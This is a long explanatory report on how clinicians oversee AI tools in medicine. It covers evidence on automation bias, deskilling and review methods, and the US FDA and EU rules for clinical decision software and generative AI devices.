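The first substantial evidence on Gitau's concern, that specialists may lose skill as software takes over routine work, came from four Polish centres that had started to use AI to highlight polyps during some colonoscopies. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma,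 a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

If the fall reflects lost skill, it is serious. An American study of more than 300,000 colonoscopies found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer among that doctor's patients.

But the study was observational, and something else may have changed. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier or had a different mix of patients. In the second period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below the earlier rate. This kind of AI normally raises detection in trials, so if doctors had only lost the habit of searching unaided, the rate with AI should have stayed high. Three months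 is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Reduced effort seems at least as likely as lost skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, physicians named loss of skill among their concerns about AI, though the survey did not measure whether their skills had declined. The concern is probably greatest for trainees, who may never learn a skill if software has always supplied it. A study comparing experienced doctors before and after they start using AI can't detect that.

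### Judging the case before seeing the output

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to write down their own judgment in every case before seeing the model's answer, and would send any case where the two differ to a second clinician. Because the first clinician's judgment is independent of the model's answer, a difference is a useful sign that the case needs another look. In their hypothetical audit, the two would differ in at least 14% of cases, so the second reviews would add considerable work.

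The experimental results are less clear-cut than the theory. In Everett's trial, the doctors who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI first, and they did 8.9 percentage points worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right, however, so being influenced by it tended to improve doctors' scores. If the AI had made more errors, the doctors who answered first might have done better. In a small 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Writing down an answer seems to make people hold on to it, which limits both the harm from a poor tool and the benefit of a good one.

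The software has to be independent too. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given those answers, and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who saw her own diagnoses repeated would naturally have felt reassured. The simplest remedy is to run the model before the doctor types anything and keep the result hidden until she has answered.

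For the same reason, a high rate of agreement between doctors and software is weak evidence of safety unless each reached its answer separately. Supporters of an automated prescription-renewal scheme in Utah, for example, cite such a rate.

Evidence from real patients supports independent reading. In the ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm, which Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, two radiologists and an AI system separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and any suspicious result went to a joint discussion. One radiologist plus the AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. This arrangement suits screening because many countries already pay for two readings and nobody needs an answer within minutes. It suits sepsis alerts less well, because the alert is what brings the doctor to the patient.

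### Showing uncertainty and directing review

A doctor who knew which of a tool's outputs were uncertain could check those more carefully. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch recommends displaying a probability with each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel responsible for their own decisions. DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of a similar idea with 72 doctors, who see the model's average accuracy and a colour that signals its confidence in each case. The trial uses six written cases, so it can't establish how such colours work on a busy ward.

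Confidence signals help only if they are accurate. A prediction tool's probabilities can be badly calibrated in a new hospital, and a language model can express a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. The radiologists in Rajpurkar's research did best with AI help when they were uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice worsened their performance. He therefore suggests letting the AI handle the cases in which it is confident, which would take clinicians out of many decisions. Clinicians would handle the rest and see the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

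In a more modest approach, a clinician looks at every case but spends more effort on the risky ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which participants had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check all of them and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses. Clinicians are also short of time, though grading exams is very different from treating patients. For hospitals, Amoei and colleagues suggest concentrating on rare or severe illnesses, citations that don't support a claim, and cases in which the model gives different answers when run twice.

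Directed review has the strongest clinical evidence of any of these remedies. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the images with the highest score and one radiologist read the rest, with the AI's marks to help. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. The AI group had 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which can be a sign that single readers are missing them, were no more common in the AI group.

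Clinicians are most likely to miss an error when the tool wrongly scores a case as low risk, because the score leads them to give the case less attention. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still looked at the low-risk images. A hospital that stopped reviewing low-risk cases would need to check a random sample of them to find out what it was missing.

### Review time, planted cases and logs

There is wide agreement that reviewers need enough time, but much less evidence on how much is enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists adequate time among the organisational conditions for effective oversight, along with clear responsibilities and the power to intervene. In a 2024 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, sometimes under time pressure. They abandoned a correct estimate for wrong AI advice about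 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Before installing a tool, a hospital can check whether it has enough staff by multiplying the expected number of alerts by the minutes each one needs and comparing the result with the staff time available.

Planted test cases measure the catch rate directly. Airport security systems project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, then immediately show the screener whether she spotted the fake. The breast-screening study by Evans and colleagues shows that hospitals can also plant cases, and that doing so can reveal a far higher miss rate than a test session would. The study did not test whether regular planted cases make radiologists more alert.

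A fake sepsis alert used to test clinicians could pull a nurse away from a real patient, so the hospital should tell her it is a test as soon as she responds and keep it out of everyone's records. Individual results would be too imprecise to use for discipline. A doctor who catches 8 of 10 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Results pooled across a department for a year could show whether having clinicians check the AI is worthwhile.

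Logs of overrides are easier to obtain, since most record systems already store them. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff volunteers in a programme called Clickbusters reviewed the hospital's alerts, removed or rewrote the bad ones and cut the weekly total by about 15%. This is good evidence that review can reduce the burden of alerts, but it doesn't show that review reduces harm to patients.

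A log of overrides alone leaves out automation bias, because it omits the cases where a doctor accepted a wrong answer. The hospital also has to sample the outputs that clinicians accepted, record what each clinician thought before seeing the output if the system captures it, and have someone establish what was wrong with the patient. The Kenyan researchers did roughly this for 1,000 alerts. Without the panel's verdicts, they would have seen only that clinicians followed the advice at least partly in 77% of cases, which looks like a success.

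## United States federal rules for clinical AI

Federal law leaves most questions about who may make a clinical decision to the states and mainly regulates the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees clinical software only if it counts as a medical device. Since 2016, some software for clinicians has not counted as a device, provided that they can check the basis of its advice themselves. Congress in effect relied on clinicians to catch errors in tools that the FDA doesn't review.

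The law professor I. Glenn Cohen said in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that the vast majority of medical AI is never reviewed by a federal regulator.

### The four criteria

The 2016 law is the 21st Century Cures Act, and the agency explains how it reads the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Decision support falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

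1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them in deciding about a patient.

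The first two criteria concern the data. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Hourly oxygen and heart rate readings also form a pattern, even if the software takes them from the patient's record. A tool that uses them to predict patient deterioration therefore fails the first criterion. Vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a pattern.

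The third criterion excludes all software that advises patients or their families. It also excludes software that gives a specific directive and software whose developer intends it to replace a clinician's judgment. For the FDA, anyone with a state license, registration or certification to provide care is a health care professional, so the person checking the tool may be a nurse, a pharmacist or a social worker.

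In two of the FDA's examples, the fourth criterion alone determines whether a tool is a device. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and rank authorised treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. Neither decision is urgent. The cancer tool is not a device, because it gives the clinician the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression tool is a device because it does neither.

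The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The software should also display anything unusual about a patient's case, such as a missing test result. A developer may use another method if it lets clinicians review the basis of the advice.

The criterion concerns the information a developer provides, which clinicians might not use. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether clinicians can use it. A doctor with 30 seconds for each alert will not read a summary of the validation study. Even if she did, she would learn how accurate the tool is on average, but not why it flagged her patient. She also cannot work through a model with 650 predictors by hand, as she could with a guideline.

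### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a new version on 6 January 2026. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger, two lawyers who advise device companies, call it unusual that the agency made such large changes without asking for public comment. The FDA replaced the document again on 29 January, but only to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from its discussion of the third criterion.

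Under the 2022 guidance, software was a medical device if it gave a clinician one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. These criteria covered most of the prediction tools that hospitals use.

Under the 2026 guidance, a specific output still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The software is still legally a device. As Gonzalez and Newberger point out, the FDA can later change this policy without changing its reading of the statute, so a company that relies on the policy has less security than one whose product Congress has exempted.

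The agency illustrates the limits of this policy with pairs of similar tools:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA keeps the tool under review |
|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk over the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time readings, to guide immediate action |
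| Choice of treatment pathway for chronic low back pain | Choice of pathway for acute back pain from an injury or other emergency |

The cardiovascular score also loses its protection if it uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation. The two examples suggest that a time frame of 90 days is long enough for a score to keep its protection and that 24 hours is too short. Gonzalez and Newberger complain that the FDA doesn't specify a cutoff between the two. They also warn that inadequately validated risk scores can endanger patients, and ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of safety.

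That concern is reasonable. A badly calibrated ten-year heart risk score can lead thousands of people to take a drug they don't need or go without one they do. The harm is slow and each doctor has time to think, but she can't tell from her own patients that the score is wrong.

Under the new guidance, developers can also disclose less. They can summarise their general approach and put the most useful information first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. Shorter explanations may be easier for busy clinicians to use, but they also make it easier for developers to leave out weaknesses.

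### Automation bias and urgent decisions

Under the fourth criterion, the FDA considers how automated the software is and how quickly the clinician must act. The agency says automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software did not prompt them. It says this bias increases in urgent situations, when clinicians have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot meet the fourth criterion, however well the developer explains the software.

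This is a sensible reason to review urgent tools, but more time does not reliably protect clinicians from automation bias. The FDA supports its account with a 2004 conference paper from aerospace research. In the later mammography experiments, radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though they faced no emergency. The rule may therefore be better at identifying tools whose errors do harm fastest than tools whose errors clinicians are most likely to miss.

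### Sepsis alerts, suicide scores and outbreak forecasts

The FDA's list of devices includes software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. Such software fails the third or fourth criterion, even if it uses only ordinary medical records. Replacing the alarm with a percentage would probably not change this, because a prediction of sepsis in the next few hours is as urgent as the 24-hour cardiovascular score.

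FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking but is not legally binding. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation, and the 2022 guidance already listed sepsis alerts as devices.

The guidance contains no example about suicide risk, so a tool's regulatory status depends on which example it most resembles. Suppose a company sold a tool like the original REACH VET model. Its inputs are medical information, such as diagnoses and emergency visits, with no images or signals. Staff receive a list once a month and have days to call each patient. The tool closely resembles the guidance's example of a long-term cardiovascular score, so the company could argue for enforcement discretion. The company would also have to explain the model well enough for a clinician to review it, which is easier with 61 weighted items than with several combined models.

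The FDA could reply that a tool predicting 30-day suicide risk is closer to another of its examples, a tool that predicts when heart failure patients will need hospitalization. The agency treats the heart failure tool as a device that supports time-critical decisions, though it names no time limit. A score that an emergency department uses to decide whether a patient can go home tonight is much easier to classify. That decision is urgent, so the score should count as a device.

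The same model could therefore need authorisation for use in the emergency department but not for monthly phone calls. That fits the evidence on suicide prediction, which supports using scores for outreach far more strongly than for detention. But the legal requirement depends on how urgent the decision is, not on whether it takes away someone's liberty. A well-documented score used in non-urgent decisions about long-term commitment might not need review.

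The guidance also does not mention outbreak forecasts. The four criteria concern recommendations about individual patients, and a forecast of next month's flu admissions contains no such recommendations. A separate part of the Cures Act exempts administrative software, including software that handles admissions and information about patient populations. A hospital that uses a forecast to plan its staffing should therefore need no FDA authorisation. A tool that combined the forecast with estimates of each patient's chance of having flu would have to meet the four criteria.

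The administrative exemption also covers software that determines eligibility for health benefits, so the FDA can't regulate much of the software that insurers use to deny coverage. The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), an opinion piece, lists outbreak detection and insurers' denials among the uses that need a coordinated federal framework and lack one. This gap matters more for denials than for outbreak forecasts, which probably don't need device regulation because no patient's treatment follows directly from them.

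### Routes to market

A company whose software is a regulated device usually reaches the market by one of three routes. Most use the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The American Hospital Association says more than 96% of AI-enabled devices go through 510(k), according to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment managers. The De Novo process is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the strongest evidence.

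In April 2024, the FDA authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo process. The tool, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, combines up to 22 measurements, including vital signs and blood tests. It places patients in one of four categories based on their risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours. Clinicians must not base a diagnosis on the score alone.

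Bhargava and colleagues reported the supporting study in *NEJM AI* in 2024. The tool had an AUROC of 0.81 on 698 patients from hospitals that had played no part in building it. Doctors had already ordered blood cultures for these patients because they suspected an infection. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the tool would find sepsis that nobody suspects, as hospitals hope alerts that scan every patient on a ward will do. The study measured how well the tool sorted patients by risk and did not test whether using it saved lives.

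That is normal for software of this kind. The FDA asks for reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective for its stated purpose. If that purpose is to estimate risk, an accuracy study can provide the assurance. A hospital can infer from authorisation that someone independent has examined the evidence, but not whether its own nurses will act on the score or how many false alarms they will get.

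A De Novo decision also helps later companies by creating a new category of device with its own conditions. Other developers can then use 510(k) by comparing their products with the first one. The FDA cleared the Johns Hopkins tool TREWS in May 2026. A chain of comparisons can lead back to one modest study, so later tools may reach the market with no better evidence than the first had.

### Planned updates and monitoring

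Normally, a company that changes a device in a way that could affect its safety must apply to the FDA again. This works better for a hip implant than for a prediction model, which may need recalibrating every year. The FDA therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes what the company intends to change, how it will test each change and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

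For example, the developer of a sepsis tool could propose to retrain it annually and release the new version only if it catches at least as many cases as the old one, with no more false alarms, on recent records from ten hospitals. Adding children or a new type of blood test would fall outside the plan and need a new application. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans date from 2020, several years before Congress authorised them and the agency wrote guidance.

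A plan permits updates but does not ensure that anyone notices when a tool needs one. Companies must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about some malfunctions. This reporting works fairly well for a pump that breaks. It works less well for a sepsis tool that misses a patient, because the software has usually run normally and any death looks like one from sepsis.

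In September 2025 the FDA requested comments on how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025). The request added no duties. Healthcare Dive reported that in the responses, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and an industry group called the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations for using AI in September 2025. The Harvard Gazette reports that the burden of following them falls largely on individual hospitals. Cohen told the Gazette that evaluating and monitoring AI can be too expensive for some hospitals. A small hospital is also likely to have too few cases to detect a decline in a tool's accuracy, so making each hospital monitor its tools separately is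 an inefficient way to find problems.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

The four criteria and the 510(k) process suit software that gives one type of answer to one type of question. Generative AI, such as a language model, can answer almost any question and may word its answer differently each time. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

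The FDA says on its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose any change in how the agency regulates these devices. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to adopt the paper's ideas.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts risk by what the software does and by how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. The first factor has four levels: informing without directing, directing someone to act, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The consequences range from limited to severe.

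Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example of the low end of the first axis and prescribing a drug as an example of the high end. A sepsis score would count as informative on the first axis and severe on the second. The two axes therefore separate severity from whether the output directs the clinician, whereas the January guidance treats an urgent score as if it directed the clinician.

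Chatbot conversations are harder to classify because a chatbot may begin by explaining what chest pain can mean and end by telling the user to stay at home. The FDA is considering whether to assess risk across a whole, realistic conversation. The paper also acknowledges that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive.

The FDA models its approach to testing on how doctors qualify. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that nobody tests clinicians on "every scenario they may encounter". Medical schools and licensing boards test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and reasoning, then let the doctor practise under supervision. The FDA's version has two stages. In the first, benchmarking, the company runs the device through standard tests of medical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. In the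 second, clinical confirmation, the company checks the device in conditions closer to practice. This could involve past patients' records, conversations with actors playing patients, a hospital trial in which the device's output doesn't affect care, or a study with real patients.

A sample of questions is better evidence of a doctor's ability than of a language model's. A doctor who can diagnose a rare lung disease will almost certainly recognise a heart attack, but software can do well on hard cases and fail on easy ones. The Progressive cites a 2026 study in which a language model underestimated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies in a structured test. Other language models have scored higher than doctors on difficult written cases. The second stage therefore matters more than the first, and the paper does not specify how many patients it should involve.

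In the paper, the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, companies could repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for falling performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising.

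Reviewing a sample large enough to detect a rise in harmful advice can take clinicians many hours. Suppose a device gives harmful advice in 1% of cases and an update raises this to 2%. Clinicians who review 100 outputs a month would expect to find one harmful output before the update and two after it, too small a difference to notice. With 2,500 outputs, they would expect 25 and 50, a difference that chance would rarely produce. At three minutes per output, this larger review would take 125 hours a month. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

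An update may also come from a company the FDA does not regulate. Many medical products will run on a general model that another firm built and can change at any time. According to Covington, the FDA would hold the device manufacturer responsible for testing the finished product, and the agency is asking how manufacturers could detect and respond to such changes. Firms that build general models could also voluntarily file confidential information about them with the FDA, and device companies could refer to it in their applications.

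### Competing comments and next steps

More than 500 comments had arrived by the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want companies to answer for the safety and performance of their tools because companies are best placed to evaluate them. Companies know more about how a model works, but a hospital knows how its staff use it, so neither can fully evaluate the tool alone.

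The AMA called for oversight in proportion to risk. Business groups also want this, but disagree with others about what it should involve. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a company needs, but not to create new legal categories (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It wants the FDA to settle first which software counts as a device. It also asks for worked examples, because without them two companies could place similar products at different levels.

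The Chamber objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It prefers testing whether a device can do particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. It also points out that sending too many people to hospital does harm, as does sending too few. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but these are good points, and testing by task would fit the evidence that a model's abilities are uneven.

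Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA could adopt such a system without Congress. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, but closer monitoring after sale may require new powers. According to the Mondaq article on how the paper breaks from the past, the approach would almost certainly require changes to the law.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate legal framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. University hospitals build many prediction tools for their own patients, while device law is mainly about products that companies sell. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes his proposal, published in *JAMA Health Forum*, which argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed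 by RAPS supported the plan.

A hospital that builds a tool from its own records avoids some of the errors that appear when a tool is used on a different patient population, and can correct the model quickly. But the people judging the tool may be the ones who built it, so a separate framework for such tools would need some outside check. It would also need a rule for tools that spread to other hospitals, as TREWS did when it expanded from one university to dozens of hospitals.

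The FDA intends to turn the comments into "formal policy guidance", both on generative AI in general and on particular topics, according to Rick Abramson, who directs its digital health centre (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency was still planning that policy as of 3 November 2026. Covington warns that the guidance could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that.

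In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to at least two generative tools that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. This status gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development and review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

### Transparency in health records

A different federal office certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Since January 2025, it has required companies that supply prediction tools as part of this certified software to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool. These include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, how well it performs and whether it performs fairly across groups. The requirement covers tools that the FDA does not regulate, so it could help clinicians question a score that no federal agency has examined.

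The rule sets no minimum standard of accuracy. A company can also mark some items as unavailable, including results from outside data. Those results would have been among the most useful facts about Epic's first sepsis model. A hospital that sees an item marked unavailable still learns that it should do its own testing before it turns the tool on.

In December 2025, the same office proposed to remove these disclosures, often called model cards, as part of a wider plan to cut certification requirements. The proposal doesn't change anyone's duties until the office makes it final, so hospitals that rely on model cards will need to check its status. Removing the cards would weaken the case for the FDA's lighter approach, because clinicians can hardly review the basis of a score without knowing how its developer built or tested it.

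### Discrimination through decision tools

The last of these rules applies to the users of a tool, whoever made it. Under 45 CFR 92.210, part of a 2024 regulation, hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding may not use decision support tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The rule covers tools that support clinical decisions whether or not they use AI, so it applies to a paper flowchart for allocating ventilators as well as to a sepsis model.

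Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of the protected characteristics as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the organisation's size and resources, and on what the developer has told it. A large hospital group might compare a tool's error rates across groups of patients, while a small clinic might only ask the developer for such a comparison.

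These duties would not have covered the spending-based tool that underestimated the needs of Black patients, because it did not use race. A hospital using the tool would still have been subject to the general ban on discrimination, but neither active duty would have prompted it to examine the tool. Many clinical scores do use age, usually for good medical reasons, so a hospital that follows the rule literally may devote much of its effort to tools that are fair.

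In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The ruling left in place the duties on decision tools as they apply to race, age, disability and the other protected characteristics.

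## European, British and international rules

American device law exempts some software because a clinician can check its advice, but EU law has no such exemption. EU law classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. It requires that people be able to oversee the riskier systems, but does not generally require a doctor to make each decision.

### How the EU classes decision software

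The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that a manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, including prediction and prognosis. Under the older law, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in the 2017 *Snitem* case that software which checks an individual patient's prescriptions for excessive doses and dangerous interactions is a device, even though it does not act on the body. Outbreak forecasts fall outside the regulation because EU guidance limits it to software meant to benefit individual patients.

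Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment:

- Class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible decline in someone's health
- Class IIb if it could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery
- Class IIa in all other cases

Most other software is in class I, and its manufacturer can itself declare that it complies. For class IIa and above, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must assess the product first.

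Read literally, Rule 11 would put every sepsis alert in class III, since a wrong decision about sepsis can kill. Guidance from the EU's group of national device regulators softens this by also considering how much the software contributes to the decision:

| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives the clinician's next steps | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
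| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A sepsis alert that prompts staff to start treatment probably belongs in class IIb. A manufacturer that presents the same score as background information could argue for class IIa, which brings a lighter assessment. The guidance therefore relies on the clinician's judgment, much as the FDA's criteria do, but doctors on a busy ward may treat the score as an instruction however the company describes it.

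The classes also reflect harm to health, not loss of liberty, so needlessly detaining someone because of a suicide-risk score would not in itself put the score in a higher class.

### From device class to high-risk AI

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk AI systems. An AI system that is a medical device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which is normally the case for classes IIa, IIb and III. Gitau writes that the Act classifies diagnostic AI as high-risk. This is nearly always true in practice, but only because Rule 11 leaves so little diagnostic software in class I.

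Under the device regulation, products that a hospital makes and uses only on its own patients are exempt from most requirements, including assessment by a notified body, if no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs. A sepsis model that a university hospital trained on its own records could therefore avoid the high-risk status that an identical commercial model would have.

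*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Some are hard to apply to medicine. Gitau points out that the Act requires high-quality data but does not specify what quality means when experts disagree about the right label, as they may about when a patient's sepsis began.

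### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the Act concerns human oversight and mainly binds the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the hospital to take, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

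- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

For a sepsis tool, this could mean that the doctor knows whether a score of 30 is a probability or a position on a scale, and which patients the tool was never tested on. She must be free to withhold antibiotics despite an alert. Somebody must also be able to switch the alerts off, as the University of Michigan did in April 2020, and the hospital would then need another way to monitor the patients staff had relied on the tool to watch.

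All five items are abilities, which the provider must ensure only "as appropriate and proportionate". Oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The list does not require the overseer to be a doctor or to approve each output before it affects the patient. Software that started a treatment itself under a clinician's supervision could in principle comply, though device certification or national law on who may practise medicine might still prevent its use.

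The Act does set a rule for individual cases when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Article 14 forbids the user to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border control. The Act has no equivalent rule for decisions about a ventilator, an operation or a psychiatric bed.

The article's provision on automation bias is probably too weak. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, but even doctors trained in AI did worse when an AI gave them bad advice. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

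Much therefore depends on how anyone checks that oversight is effective. A provider could use a checklist to confirm that the screen has an override button and the manual mentions automation bias, or it could measure how many planted errors ordinary staff catch. A regulator could learn whether oversight works only from the second test, and Article 14 does not specify either.

### What hospitals must do

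A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a deployer under the Act. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, the provider builds the means of oversight and the deployer staffs it. The guide also lists ways oversight can fail, such as an override that needs a superior's approval or a warning that appears only in a log that nobody reads during a shift.

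The word "support" may turn out to be important, because a junior doctor with no time to review her alerts has the authority to override them but hardly has the support to do so. However, the Act sets no minimum time or staffing level, so a regulator would have to argue from the facts of each hospital that support was lacking.

Hospitals must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. They must also make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If a hospital took a general chatbot that was not high-risk and set it to rank emergency patients, the hospital would itself become a provider and take on the developer's duties for that use.

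### Emergency triage

The Act also covers some medical AI through Annex III, which lists uses that are high-risk whether or not the software is a medical device. The list includes systems that assess emergency calls or decide which ambulance goes first, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The Act doesn't define the last phrase. It clearly covers software that ranks people arriving at an emergency department, and it could well cover a tool that ranks candidates for a ventilator. It is less clear whether it covers a sepsis alert in the same department.

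Under the EU AI Act, providers can sometimes avoid the high-risk label for an Annex III system by showing that it does only a narrow or preparatory task. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. Profiling includes predicting someone's health from personal data, so few triage tools could qualify.

If a system is on this list, patients have rights that the device route does not give them. The hospital must tell them that it is using the system. If they believe that a significant decision based on its output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a doctor made the final decision. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before using it. A patient treated because of a sepsis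 alert has none of these rights under the AI Act unless the alert also counts as triage.

Annex III of the EU AI Act treats refusals of cover inconsistently. It includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services and systems that set prices for private health insurance, but it does not mention software that a private insurer uses to refuse a claim.

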